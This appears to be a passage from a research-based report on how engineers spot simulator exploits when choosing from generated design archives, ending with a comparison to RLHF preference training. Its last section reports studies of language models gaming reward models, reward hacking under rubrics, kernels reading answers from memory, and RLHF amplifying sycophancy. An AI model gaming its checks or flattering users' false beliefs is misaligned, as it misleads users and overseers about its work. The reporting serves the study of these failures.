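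The model treats β as fixed, but people usually miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images that contained a target from 50% to 1%, and the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports these figures and lists later studies that found the same effect with baggage scans, mammograms, skin lesions and road hazards.

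Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They examined whether people become worse at telling targets from other things when targets are rare, or demand stronger evidence before reporting one. The ability to tell them apart did not change reliably, but the demand for evidence rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. In the model, β rises and α falls as q gets smaller. A designer who reacted this way to a mostly sound archive would accept more of its few exploits and reject fewer good designs.

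The average is probably somewhat too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met the criteria had enough data to include. In most of the rare-target conditions, targets appeared in 2% to 5% of trials. This is close to the 5% assumed for the archive, so the effect would matter even if exploits were not extremely rare.

Expertise does not seem to prevent this. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* describes a study by Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe, who inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later reviewed the same 100 cases in one session,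 so half the cases they saw had cancer, and they missed 12%. They presumably knew the session was part of a study, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

How common each kind of exploit is may also matter more than the total share of exploits. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analyzed millions of searches for 78 kinds of illegal items in an airport-screening game. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Exploits might similarly make up 5% of an archive but include only one example of each kind.

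Designers could do worse than the people in these experiments because they may not know what an exploit would look like, whereas people in a search experiment know that they are looking for a T or a gun. But designers could also do better because they can take longer. In one of the letter experiments, people took only about three seconds to decide that a target was absent.

Designers also rarely find out right away whether they judged a design correctly. Caruso and colleagues found that the effect was larger when people got feedback after every answer. They also describe experiments in which people sorted items one at a time without feedback and began to include more borderline cases in a category when it became rare. If designers behave like this, they may start to reject odd but sound designs once they have removed the obvious exploits. It is therefore uncertain how far the miss rates from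 search experiments apply to an archive.

#### Planting known exploits

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, report that making people wait before they answer, or showing them which parts of an image they have not looked at, has not helped them find rare targets in the laboratory. They instead mixed 50 extra images with known targets into 250 ordinary ones, of which only 10% had a target, and showed people where the target was after each extra image. People then found more of the targets in the ordinary images, and false alarms stayed rare.

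However, in another experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often the extra images contained that kind. Planting brackets with no metal around the screw holes might help an engineer find other brackets with this flaw, but probably not ones with a badly placed brace. Planted exploits would still be useful for measuring β.

Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier test of seven remedies. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting known cases was no more effective at finding cancers than having two people screen the images.

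A shorter review may help reviewers stay attentive. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compared 60 people's searches for rare and common targets, and attributes the misses of rare targets mainly to wandering attention. An engineer's attention seems likely to wander more over 577 airfoils than over ten prototypes, although nobody has tested this.

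### Does a larger choice lead to a worse one?

SensiLab writes that the number of possibilities from generative systems can overwhelm designers. Psychologists have studied a similar problem, choice overload, in which more options make people less willing to choose or less satisfied with their choice. In the best-known experiment, shoppers saw a display of either 6 or 24 jams. Of those who saw the small display, 30% later bought a jam, compared with 3% of those who saw the large one.

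The effect is much less dependable than this result suggests. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 comparisons from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants and found an average effect of practically zero (0.02 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.12). A repeat of the jam experiment with 504 people in Germany also found no effect.

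The number of options can matter even though its average effect was zero. The results varied more than chance would explain, with overload in some experiments and a preference for more options in others. People with expertise or clear preferences benefited from having more options, which suggests that experienced designers may cope well with many designs.

The amount of information about each option may matter more than the number of options. In two experiments by Greifeneder, Scheibehenne and Kleber, people chose from either 6 or 30 products:

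| Product | Attributes described | Effect of offering more options |
|---|---|---|
| Pencils | 1 | −0.12 |
| Pencils | 6 | 0.81 |
| MP3 players | 4 | −0.28 |
| MP3 players | 9 | 0.54 |

A positive number means overload. People did worse with the larger choice only when they had many attributes to compare. *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice* (Misuraca, Nixon and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes overload as a result of decisions that are too difficult for people's mental resources. Comparing even a few housing layouts could therefore be tiring if each has four scores and three features, and hiding some scores at first might help as much as hiding some layouts.

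In *Multilevel Multivariate Meta-analysis with Application to Choice Overload*, McShane and Böckenholt (2017) found that the effect also varies considerably with what researchers measure. Most experiments measured satisfaction or willingness to choose, which are poor guides to whether a designer notices an exploit, because someone can be happy with a shell whose drag prediction is wrong.

The experiments also used far fewer options than an archive contains, with an average of 7 in the smaller sets and 34 in the larger ones. In the comparison closest in size to an archive in the 2010 review, 65 people chose from either 60 or 300 wallpapers, and the effect was 0.54, which is moderate overload. But this was one small experiment with a hypothetical purchase, so it is weak evidence about a designer choosing among 577 airfoils.

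### Exploring 16,800 monitor stands

*Dream Lens* (Matejka, Glueck and colleagues, 2018) is the closest study of people working with a large set of generated designs. Researchers at Autodesk generated 16,800 stands that raise a computer monitor 80 millimeters above a desk, varying the loads that a stand had to carry and the settings of the program that shaped it. They did not use an illumination algorithm, so the stands had not competed for bins and many were nearly identical.

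At 30 seconds per stand, a full review would take 140 hours. The researchers reduced the set to 1,242 stands by keeping six stages from each run of the program instead of all 74, and by removing stands with a property more than four standard deviations from the average. Reviewing the remaining stands would still take more than ten hours.

The Dream Lens software lets the user narrow down the set of stands. It shows pictures of all the stands beside controls for 20 properties, such as weight and strain under load. The user can set a range for a property, and stands outside that range disappear. Another view lays the stands on top of each other, and clicking on a spot removes every stand with material there.

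Users can also give examples of stands they like or dislike. The program then ranks the whole set by similarity to these examples. If the stands that a user likes have similar weights but very different shapes, the program gives weight more influence on the ranking. An engineer could mark an exploit as disliked to move similar ones down the list, but this would work only if the measured properties reflect the flaw.

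In a laboratory study, six people who had never used generative design software completed ten tasks, including finding stands suitable for 3D printing, in less than 95 seconds each. This shows that filters can make a large set quick to search when people know what they are looking for. The tasks did not test whether people would notice a flawed stand.

Matejka and colleagues also held one-hour sessions with 17 professional designers. Some liked seeing all their options, while others found the screen overwhelming, and one complained that too many things were competing for attention. The researchers suggest grouping similar designs to make larger sets manageable.

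#### What a filter can hide or promote

Users found some of the remaining outliers especially interesting, which makes it less clear that removing the extreme ones was a good idea. Exploits and real discoveries are both likely to have unusual properties, so an automatic cut saves time but removes both before anyone can decide which are which.

A few of the stands are lopsided and look as if they would tip over. The researchers explain that these would work if bolted to the desk, because the simulation assumed that the feet were fixed in place, and present them as possible inspiration. For a user who doesn't want to drill holes in the desk, however, they would be exploits.

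Dream Lens initially sorts the stands by weight, with the lightest first. If a lopsided stand saves material by leaving out a support, it will appear near the top. A filter for low weight would similarly favor such stands by removing heavier, stable ones. The user would have fewer designs to review, but a larger share of them would be exploits, as in the example where q rose from 5% to 50%. A missing support is easy to see, but if the simulation underestimated the strain in a thin leg, a filter for low strain would favor that stand, and its picture might look normal.

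### Showing one design per group

PRODUQD, short for Prototype Discovery using Quality-Diversity, is a method from Hagg and colleagues that shortens the review by showing one design from each group of similar designs. It has five steps:

1. SAIL fills a map with designs.
2. A method called t-SNE arranges all the designs as points on a flat surface, with similar designs close together.
3. A clustering method called DBSCAN divides the points into groups, or classes.
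4. The program shows the user one prototype from each class.
5. The user selects one or more prototypes, and SAIL starts its next search from the members of those classes.

The groups depend on the designs' parameters, not on the map's features. Two airfoils in neighboring bins may therefore belong to different groups if they reach a similar height in different ways.

#### From parameters to prototypes

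The flat arrangement is necessary because clustering works badly with many parameters. As their number grows, the nearest and farthest designs end up at relatively similar distances, so groups become hard to distinguish. For each design i, t-SNE calculates how likely it would be to pick design j as a neighbor:

p(j|i) = exp(−d²ᵢⱼ / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−d²ᵢₖ / 2σᵢ²)

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between the parameters of the two designs, and the sum covers all designs other than i. The program sets σᵢ separately for each design, so that it is smaller where designs are crowded. On the flat surface, where the distance is eᵢⱼ, it uses a different formula:

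r(j|i) = (1 + e²ᵢⱼ)⁻¹ / Σₖ (1 + e²ᵢₖ)⁻¹

It then moves the points around until the two sets of probabilities match as well as possible.

Suppose airfoil B is at distance 1 from airfoil A, airfoil C is at distance 3 from A, and σ is 1. The probability of picking B as A's neighbor is then 98%, and the probability of picking C is 2%. If the program puts B at a distance of 0.5 from A on the flat surface, it has to put C about 8.2 away to give the same probabilities. C is now 16 times as far from A as B is, instead of three times. This exaggeration makes the groups easier to separate, but a large gap on the surface does not necessarily represent an equally large difference between designs.

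DBSCAN then finds places where many points are close together. It does not require the number of groups as an input, which is useful because the designer does not know it. It treats isolated points as noise and leaves them out of the groups.

The prototype of each class is its medoid, the member with the smallest total distance to the others. Hagg and colleagues chose the medoid because it is always a design that the search found, while an average of the parameters might be a bad or impossible design. If one good bracket has a hole near the top and another has it near the bottom, their average has a hole in the middle, which might be where the bracket needs to be strong.

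#### How much shorter the list became

In 30 runs on airfoils, PRODUQD found about 10 clusters in maps of 25 by 25 bins. Without t-SNE, DBSCAN found only four, and they were much less clearly separated. The second test, on car side mirrors with 51 parameters and a map of 16 by 16 bins, produced an average of 18.8 prototypes per iteration. At 30 seconds per design, these prototypes would take about nine minutes to review, compared with a little over two hours for a full map.

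The team also tested whether selecting a class would steer the next search toward similar designs. They ran PRODUQD five times on the airfoil problem, each time starting from a different class and using 500 simulations in total. The new airfoils resembled the selected prototype more closely than those from an ordinary SAIL run, and the two sets had similar true scores. Some new airfoils still fell outside the selected class because the selection determined only where the search started.

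No engineer made the selections in these tests. For the airfoils, the team selected the five largest classes and then, in each later round, the prototype closest to the first choice. For the mirrors, they began with the two prototypes that differed most. The tests therefore show that the program can produce a short list and search near a selected design, but not whether engineers would choose better or faster with it, or agree that the members of a class belong together.

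### What a prototype reveals about its class

Whether grouping protects against exploits depends on how they are spread over the classes. Suppose the 577 airfoils form ten classes of about 58 each, and the designer sees only the prototypes:

| Where the exploits are | What the designer sees | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| They fill one class | One flawed prototype | A single rejection removes them all, but a single miss lets them all through |
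| One is inside a sound class | A sound prototype | The exploit stays hidden |
| One is outside every class | Nothing | The exploit stays hidden, as would an isolated good design |
| They are in every class | Ten flawed prototypes | The designer has no sound design for comparison |

Grouping helps most with a family of similar exploits. The designer has to recognize only one flawed design, and can spend several minutes on it, instead of finding 58 one at a time. Grouping also makes the exploits less rare among the designs on view. A kind of exploit that fills one class in ten makes up 10% of the prototypes, however many bins the map has.

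The most troublesome case is a single exploit in an otherwise sound class. A bracket with almost no metal around its screw holes may differ from its neighbors in only one parameter, so t-SNE would probably place it among them. The class's prototype would be sound, so checking it would not reveal the exploit. If the designer approves the class and later takes its highest-scoring member, they may select the exploit without having looked at it.

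One remedy is to show two designs from each class, the medoid and the one with the highest score. Exploits score well, so a lone exploit is much more likely to be the highest-scoring design in its class than the most typical one. Showing both designs would take ten minutes instead of five. Hagg and colleagues suggest that the highest-scoring design could represent the class instead of the medoid, though not as a way to find exploits. If the designer saw only the highest-scoring design, a single exploit might lead them to reject 57 sound designs.

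Another remedy is for the designer to use the prototypes to choose a class, then examine all its members before picking one. Reviewing about 68 designs in total would take 34 minutes, compared with 4.8 hours for the whole map. The designer could use some of the time saved to test a few finalists in a more accurate simulator.

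## What changes when a designer's selections steer the next search?

Picking a flawed design from a finished archive leaves the designer with one flawed design, but if the program also uses the pick to decide what to generate next, the mistake spreads to the next round. Good picks spread too, so a designer can reject a type of design once and see less of it afterward. Experiments show that selections can steer a search, but in most of them a simple rule stood in for the designer. The tests with real people did not measure whether steering helps them avoid exploits, so the evidence on that question is indirect.

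### Turning a selection into a penalty

PRODUQD starts each new search from the designs the user selected, but nothing keeps the search near them. In their 2019 paper, Hagg and colleagues therefore added a penalty for designs that resemble the ones the user did not select.

After the first search, the user divides the archive into selected and deselected designs. As in PRODUQD, the program uses t-SNE to arrange all of them in two dimensions by their parameters. Because t-SNE cannot place a design that was not in the original set, the program trains two Gaussian processes, one for each coordinate, to predict a new design's position. The arrangement stays fixed during the next search because recalculating it could change which designs count as similar.

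For each new design, the program measures δ_S, the distance to the nearest selected design, and δ_D, the distance to the nearest deselected one. From these it calculates the selection drift:

d = δ_S / (δ_S + δ_D)

The drift is 0 for a design in the same place as a selected one and 1 for a design in the same place as a deselected one. The program then lowers the fitness f:

f′ = f × (1 − w·d)

The weight w sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a new bracket is at distance 1 from the nearest selected bracket and 3 from the nearest deselected one. Its drift is 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25, and with w = 0.5 it loses 12.5% of its fitness. If it carries 55 kg, it scores about 48 and loses the bin to a 50 kg bracket that has no drift.

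A penalized design can still enter the archive if its bin has nothing better. Hagg and colleagues prefer this because, early in a project, they would rather show the user an alternative than an empty bin. They suggest displaying each bin's drift so the user can see which designs are far from the selection.

### Paths through a maze

The team tested the method on a maze with three rings, each with three exits, and a starting point in the center. The archive had 900 bins for different end positions, and the fitness function favored the shortest path to each. Neither specified which exit to use. In place of a human user, a rule selected every path that left the inner ring through one particular exit.

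In the planning task, seven points described each path, so moving them slightly changed the path only slightly. In the control task, the search evolved the 92 weights of a neural network that steered a robot. A small change to the weights could make the robot turn a little more at the start and leave through a different exit. The team ran each setup six times for each of the three exits.

| Task and method | Correct exit | Wrong exit | Drift |
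|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, no selection | 33% | 66% | – |
| Planning, penalty only | 58% | 39% | 0.01 |
| Planning, seeding only | 65% | 18% | 0.17 |
| Planning, both | 72% | 7% | 0.00 |
| Control, no selection | 33% | 66% | – |
| Control, penalty only | 60% | 39% | 0.03 |
| Control, seeding only | 44% | 52% | 0.48 |
| Control, both | 60% | 36% | 0.02 |

Seeding and the penalty worked best together in the planning task. In the control task, seeding added little to the penalty, and more than a third of the robots still took the wrong exit, although the median drift was only 0.02. Some of those robots may have had much higher drift than the median. But drift measures differences between the networks' weights, and two robots with similar weights can behave differently. Hagg and colleagues suggest comparing behavior instead in such problems.

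The penalty also needs tuning. The best weight was 10 for planning and 200 for control, far above the 0.5 in the bracket example. If the formula is applied as written, a weight of 10 makes the fitness negative for any design with a drift above 0.1, which almost rules those designs out. The program may have scaled the penalty, however, since the paper describes it as a value between 0 and 1. The team could find these weights because they knew which exit was correct and could count the mistakes, which a designer choosing among car mirrors can't do.

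The rule made only one round of selections and never selected a path by mistake. Hagg and colleagues acknowledge that a user's occasional misclassifications will cause unexpected behavior. They think a user could undo a decision by removing its penalty, but they did not test this or a series of decisions.

### Moving a window across the map

Sfikas, Liapis and Yannakakis (2023), in *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity*, steer the search without a model of the user's taste. They argue that such models sacrifice some of the immediacy of the user's control. Their method, User Controlled MAP-Elites, restricts the search to a small window on the map:

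1. The program shows the user four designs from the window.
2. The user picks one.
3. The program centers the window on that design.
4. It runs MAP-Elites for a while, choosing parents only from inside the window. Their offspring can land anywhere on the map.
5. It shows four designs from the new window, and the process repeats.

The test problem was the floor plan of a Mediterranean apartment with ten spaces, including a 40-square-meter living room, two bedrooms and a balcony. A valid plan had to connect the right rooms, place all the doors and windows and keep indoor passages at least half a meter wide. Fitness measured how closely the rooms matched their intended areas. The two features were how compact the rooms were and how close the walls came to meeting at right angles. The map had 64 by 64 bins, and the window covered 9 by 9 of them, or about 2% of the map. Between selections, the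 program chose 10,000 parents.

Twelve artificial users made the selections. For example, one always picked the plan with the most compact rooms, and another always picked the plan with the fewest right angles. Four switched to a different criterion after five selections. Sfikas and colleagues compared the results after ten selections with those of a MAP-Elites variant that ignored the user.

Unguided search filled more of the map than guided search for all 12 users. But when the four designs came from near the corners of the window, guided search produced an archive whose average design suited the user better for all 12 users and whose best design did so for nine. When the four were typical designs from the window instead, the average design was better for ten users and the best design for only four. The highest fitness did not differ significantly between guided and unguided search.

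Reviewing ten rounds of four designs would take 20 minutes at 30 seconds per design, compared with 34 hours for a full map of 4,096, but the user never sees most of what the search has found. Guided search also takes time to adapt when the user's preferences change. One artificial user wanted compact rooms for five selections and then the opposite. After five more selections, guided search had roughly caught up with unguided search, and by about 25 selections in total it was ahead.

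### What artificial users can show

An artificial user is good for testing whether a program follows a consistent preference. It can repeat the same choices in every run, so differences in the results come from the methods being compared, not the user. If a program cannot follow a user who always wants square rooms, it is unlikely to do better with an architect whose choices are less consistent.

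The opposite inference, that a method that works for artificial users will also work for human designers, is much weaker. The 12 artificial users judged designs only by the map's two features, and Sfikas and colleagues say that their method works best when taste and features are related. If neither feature relates to sunlight, an architect who wants morning sun in the kitchen may find that moving the search window across the map doesn't help. Artificial users also don't get tired, overlook anything or learn what they want from the designs they see. The team left tests with human designers to future work.

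Artificial users provide no evidence of how often people miss exploits. One programmed to pick the most compact rooms will pick them even if the bedroom window faces a wall. Researchers could program an artificial user to accept a certain share of exploits by mistake and observe how far the mistakes spread, but they would need to study people to learn the actual share.

### Tests with people

Most of the tests with people come from game design. *Empowering Quality Diversity in Dungeon Design with Interactive Constrained MAP-Elites* (2019) describes a tool for designing dungeon rooms. The user steers the search by choosing which features the map uses and how finely it divides them, and by editing a room by hand, after which the search adapts to the edited room. The paper left a user study for later. Alvarez, Dahlskog and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Constrained MAP-Elites*, tested the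 algorithm by evaluating the range of rooms that each combination of features produces.

*Evaluating Mixed-Initiative Procedural Level Design Tools* (Walton, Rahat and Stovold, 2020) compared two groups of designers. One got suggestions for game levels from an evolutionary search that responded to their own designs, and the other got random suggestions. The first group was more engaged and reported that the tool inspired new ideas. This is evidence that steering can inspire designers, but it does not show that they judged the suggestions well.

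#### Predicting what the user would pick

When a user picks one parent at a time, each pick produces few new designs. A program can run extra rounds between picks, but if it chooses the parents at random, the results may have little to do with what the user wants. *Preference-Learning Emitters for Mixed-Initiative Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (Gallotta, Arulkumaran and Soros, 2022) uses a model of the user to choose the parents. An emitter is the part of an illumination algorithm that decides which bins to take parents from. A preference-learning emitter uses the user's earlier picks to predict how much they would like each bin.

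Always taking parents from the top bin would soon produce similar solutions. The best version therefore chose bins at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(L/τ), where L is the predicted preference and τ is the temperature. A higher temperature gives bins with lower predictions a better chance. If the predictions for two bins are 1 and 0.5, the first bin is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as the second at a temperature of 0.5, and 148 times as likely at 0.1.

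The model learns only from the user's picks. The bin that the user picked gets a 1 and every other filled bin gets a 0, so a design that the user disliked counts the same as one they never looked at. An exploit that the user recognized and avoided also gets a 0, so the data doesn't distinguish it from any other unpicked design.

Gallotta and colleagues tried the system on spaceships for the video game *Space Engineers*. In their own judgment, it reduced the time needed to find attractive, playable ships. They then asked players to try four versions without knowing which was which: no extra rounds, extra rounds with random parents, extra rounds from the user's latest pick, and the preference model. With each version, the players made six rounds of selections and saved a favorite ship. They then ranked the four favorites.

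Of 95 responses, 52 were valid. The rankings did not differ significantly (p = 0.764), and neither did the ratings for satisfaction, variety or fatigue. Players rated the preference model as slower than the version with no extra rounds and the version that used the latest pick. One wrote that they "basically kept getting the same shapes of ships". Gallotta and colleagues suspect that the ships were too similar and the six rounds too many to show a difference. A sample of 52 could also miss a small benefit. Still, the players did not share the developers' favorable judgment, which is a reason for caution about systems tested only by their developers or artificial users.

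#### Steering simulated cars

*From Metrics to Meaning*, whose journal version appeared in 2026, has the most data on people steering a search from MAP-Elites galleries. Visitors to a website designed simple two-dimensional cars, and a simulator scored each car by how far it traveled in 30 seconds. Each generation had 12 cars. Users could draw a car, or mark cars in a gallery to be tested again or to become parents. Three galleries came from MAP-Elites, each with 12 bins for one feature, such as average wheel size. A fourth showed random earlier cars.

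In half of the 808 sessions, people just watched. In 36% they submitted only cars from the editor, and in 14% they also selected cars from galleries.

| What people did | Average session | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Watched | 7 minutes | 124% |
| Used only the editor | 12 minutes | 243% |
| Also selected from galleries | 28 minutes | 420% |

The people who used the galleries also stayed four times as long as those who watched, which gave the algorithm more time to improve the cars. In a follow-up, 12 engineering students all got the same starting cars and 40 generations. Their use of the galleries did not correlate significantly with improvement, although 12 people are too few to rule out a correlation. On the website, the MAP-Elites galleries were more popular than the random one among people who used galleries, and every student who selected from a gallery took more cars from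 the MAP-Elites one.

Seven of the 12 students said they relied on the displayed score, while two focused on how the cars looked. One student described the effort as "simply looking for the highest values". This differs from the view of Gaier and colleagues that people typically judge designs by eye first. However, the task was to travel as far as possible, so following the score was sensible. A person can therefore steer a search without adding any judgment of their own, and in that case their selections will reinforce any flaw in the score.

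Some sessions on the website ended with impossible distances. The researchers calculated an upper limit on how far a car could travel and removed every session that exceeded it. They attribute these distances to errors in the physics simulation or to users who modified the software. A car that benefited from a physics error would have been an exploit, and its high score would have made it an attractive parent. The paper reports the automatic check but not whether any user noticed such a car.

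### What happens to an exploit

Steering can help a designer recover from an exploit. Suppose an engineer rejects the bracket with almost no metal around its screw holes, which the simulator credits with 70 kg, and selects a sound bracket that carries 48 kg. In the next search, w is 0.5 and the following brackets compete for the same bin:

| Bracket | Reported load | Drift | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
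| Sound bracket, selected | 48 kg | 0 | 48 |
| Exploit, rejected | 70 kg | 1 | 35 |
| New exploit, halfway between them | 70 kg | 0.5 | 52.5 |

The sound bracket now beats the exploit that would have displaced it in an ordinary search. If other exploits lie close to the rejected one, rejecting it penalizes them all, including ones the search has not yet found. But the new exploit, which has the same flaw and looks more like the bracket the engineer approved, wins. Raising w to 0.7 would reduce its score to 45.5 and keep it out. That change would also keep out a sound new bracket that lies at the same distance and really carries 65 kg, which would have won with w = 0.5.

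If the engineer selects the exploit by mistake and rejects the sound bracket, the penalty lowers the sound bracket's score to 24, while the exploit keeps its 70 points. With seeding, the next search also starts from the exploit. In User Controlled MAP-Elites, the window moves to the exploit, and the next four designs come from the area around it. If all four have the same flaw, the engineer has no sound bracket to compare them with, and the flaw may begin to look normal.

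Repeated selection also gives the engineer more chances to make this mistake. If each pick had a 1.7% risk of being an exploit, as in the earlier example of vetting one design, the chance of picking at least one exploit in ten independent rounds would be 16%. An early mistake may not reach the final design, because a later pick can steer the search away from it. Saving the archive before each round would let the engineer return to the sound designs without finding them again.

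### Why resemblance is not a test

The penalty adjusts the original score, which still contains the flaw, by the distance to earlier choices, so it adds no new measurement of the bracket. A design with low drift resembles something the engineer liked, possibly for its looks. Reward models, which predict human judgments of a language model's outputs, have a similar problem.

The program also has no record of why the engineer rejected a design. Suppose the engineer rejects a bracket with an unusual curved arm because it has too little metal around the holes. The penalty applies to all designs that are similar overall, so a sound bracket with the same curved arm may lose points, while a straight one with too little metal around the holes may lose none. The amount of metal there may be only one parameter among many, so it may hardly affect the distance between designs.

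An engineer who knows the reason can do better by changing what the program measures. They could require a minimum amount of metal around the holes, much as Schrum and Crosby added a rule against narrow rocket fins, or make the simulator calculate the strain there. Either change applies to every bracket, whatever it looks like. A penalty based on resemblance is more useful for preferences the engineer cannot put into words.

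Steering also adapts the archive to the engineer's judgment, which makes their own review of it a weaker check. With repeated selection, designs survive partly because they resemble ones the engineer has already approved, so any remaining exploits are more likely to be ones the engineer does not recognize. A colleague who took no part in the selections can check the final design more independently.

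## How does choosing from an archive compare with preference feedback in language-model training?

A designer who picks a wing from an archive is judging the results of a finished search. People who give preference feedback judge a language model's responses, and developers then train the model to write responses that people would prefer. The main difference is that preference training teaches the generator to win approval, even when people approve of something by mistake, while a one-time choice from an archive does not. Preference training also has the advantages of improving the generator and affecting far more outputs than anyone could inspect. No experiment seems to have compared the two directly, so the evidence comes from studies of language models and from arithmetic.

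### From comparisons to a trained model

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a typical version of preference training, which is usually called RLHF after the last words of that title:

1. People see a prompt with two responses from a language model and choose the better one.
2. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any response a score.
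3. The language model writes responses to many prompts, and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

The second step has to turn choices into scores. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability that a person prefers response A to response B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

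Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of three points gives 95%.

Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, it tries to reduce −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. In the example, this penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B, because the model gave B a lower probability. If 73 out of 100 people prefer A, the best fit is a gap of about one point between the two scores. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change any probability. A high score therefore means that people would probably prefer the response to others, though it may only be the better of two bad answers.

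People judge responses only in the first step. In one controlled experiment, Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on about 44,000 comparisons. For the third step they used 137,000 prompts from their dataset and another 369,000 that a language model had written.

The reward model stands in for people much as SAIL's surrogate stands in for the flow simulator, and both are least reliable far from their data. To see whether training exploits this, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They trained language models against the first reward model and used the second as a check. The two models' scores were similar early in training, but later the second gave lower scores than the first, which suggests that the language models had begun to exploit errors in the first.

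Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its choices. As they optimized a language model against a small reward model, the small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. One explanation is that the language model moves toward responses unlike any in the comparisons. For example, if longer answers were always better in the data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

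Developers often subtract a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from its starting point:

total reward = r − λ × KL

KL measures the distance from the original model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the term "KL budget" for the distance developers can let the model move in pursuit of higher reward. Bai and colleagues set λ to only 0.001. KL usually stayed below 100 in their runs, so the penalty was usually less than 0.1 points, and they suspected that it might be unnecessary. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty worked much like stopping the training early and did not give a better result at the same distance from the original model.

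### Other training signals in 2026

Human preferences are now one signal among several. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists two others:

- **Verifiable rewards** come from an automatic check, such as comparing a mathematical answer with a known solution.
- **Rubric rewards** come from a list of criteria. A language model judges how well a response meets each one, and a program combines the results into a score.

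*PaperGym* (2026) calls verifiable rewards the dominant method for training models to reason. *DAPO* (2025), for example, gives a response 1 point if its final answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. It also drops the KL penalty, because a model that learns to reason at length may have to move far from its starting point.

Training on verifiable rewards is more like searching against a fitness function than like preference training, because it uses no model of human approval. A gap in the check can still produce exploits, like the CUDA kernels that read the correct answer from memory. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that verifiable rewards are reliable but need outcomes that a program can check, while preference models apply broadly but can be opaque. It describes several systems that combine the two.

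*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) reports tests showing that reward signals can be brittle even when they cover a broad range of tasks. For example, a rubric may leave out an important way to fail. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), strong AI judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, but strong judges without the rubric preferred the model from before training. The gains were mostly in criteria, such as completeness, that reward a response for including something.

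### The two arrangements side by side

| | One choice from an archive | Preference feedback |
|---|---|---|
| What the search optimizes | The fitness function | Predicted human approval, often with other rewards |
| When people judge | After the search | Before training, and sometimes between rounds |
| Number of judgments | One final choice, perhaps after viewing hundreds of designs | Often tens of thousands of comparisons |
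| Who judges | Usually the designer responsible for the result | Paid raters, users or experts |
| Independent test afterward | A new simulation or a physical test | Straightforward for mathematics or code, harder for advice |
| Cost of one mistaken judgment | The designer may build a flawed design | Usually very little |

A choice among 577 airfoils gives at most 9.2 bits of information (log₂ 577) about what the designer likes. Each comparison in preference feedback gives at most one bit, so 44,000 comparisons can give up to 44,000 bits. Developers need this much information to train a useful reward model, but it can also describe the raters' blind spots in detail.

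The designer usually knows what the design is for and has to live with the consequences of the choice. Raters may do neither. The usefulness of their feedback also depends on the question they are asked. To collect data on harmful requests, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmful of two responses. The model could therefore learn what to avoid, but the data contained few examples of a thoughtful reply. Some early models recommended therapy to users who expressed any distress.

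#### One mistake and a shared bias

Preference feedback does better in the last row of the table. If one rater out of 44,000 picks the wrong response by accident, the other comparisons will largely outweigh it. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* argues more broadly that training is robust to erroneous rewards. A designer makes only one choice, so a single mistake can put an exploit into production unless a later test catches it.

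A bias that many raters share is more dangerous in preference training than in choosing from an archive. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyze how people's preference for responses that agree with them can make a trained model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to endorse a user's belief even when it is false.

With the KL penalty, ideal training multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(r/λ), where r is the response's reward and λ is the weight of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose users state a false belief and the model agrees with them 30% of the time before this training. Raters prefer the agreeable reply in 73% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it one point higher. With λ = 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2.7, and the model agrees 54% of the time. With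 λ = 0.5, training multiplies the odds by about 7.4, and the model agrees 76% of the time.

The example assumes that all agreeable replies get one score and all corrections another. In the general result, sycophancy increases when agreeable replies are overrepresented among high-reward replies. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that such reward gaps were common and changed the models' behavior in every configuration they tried. The effect almost disappears if the original model nearly always corrects the user, because there is little agreement to amplify.

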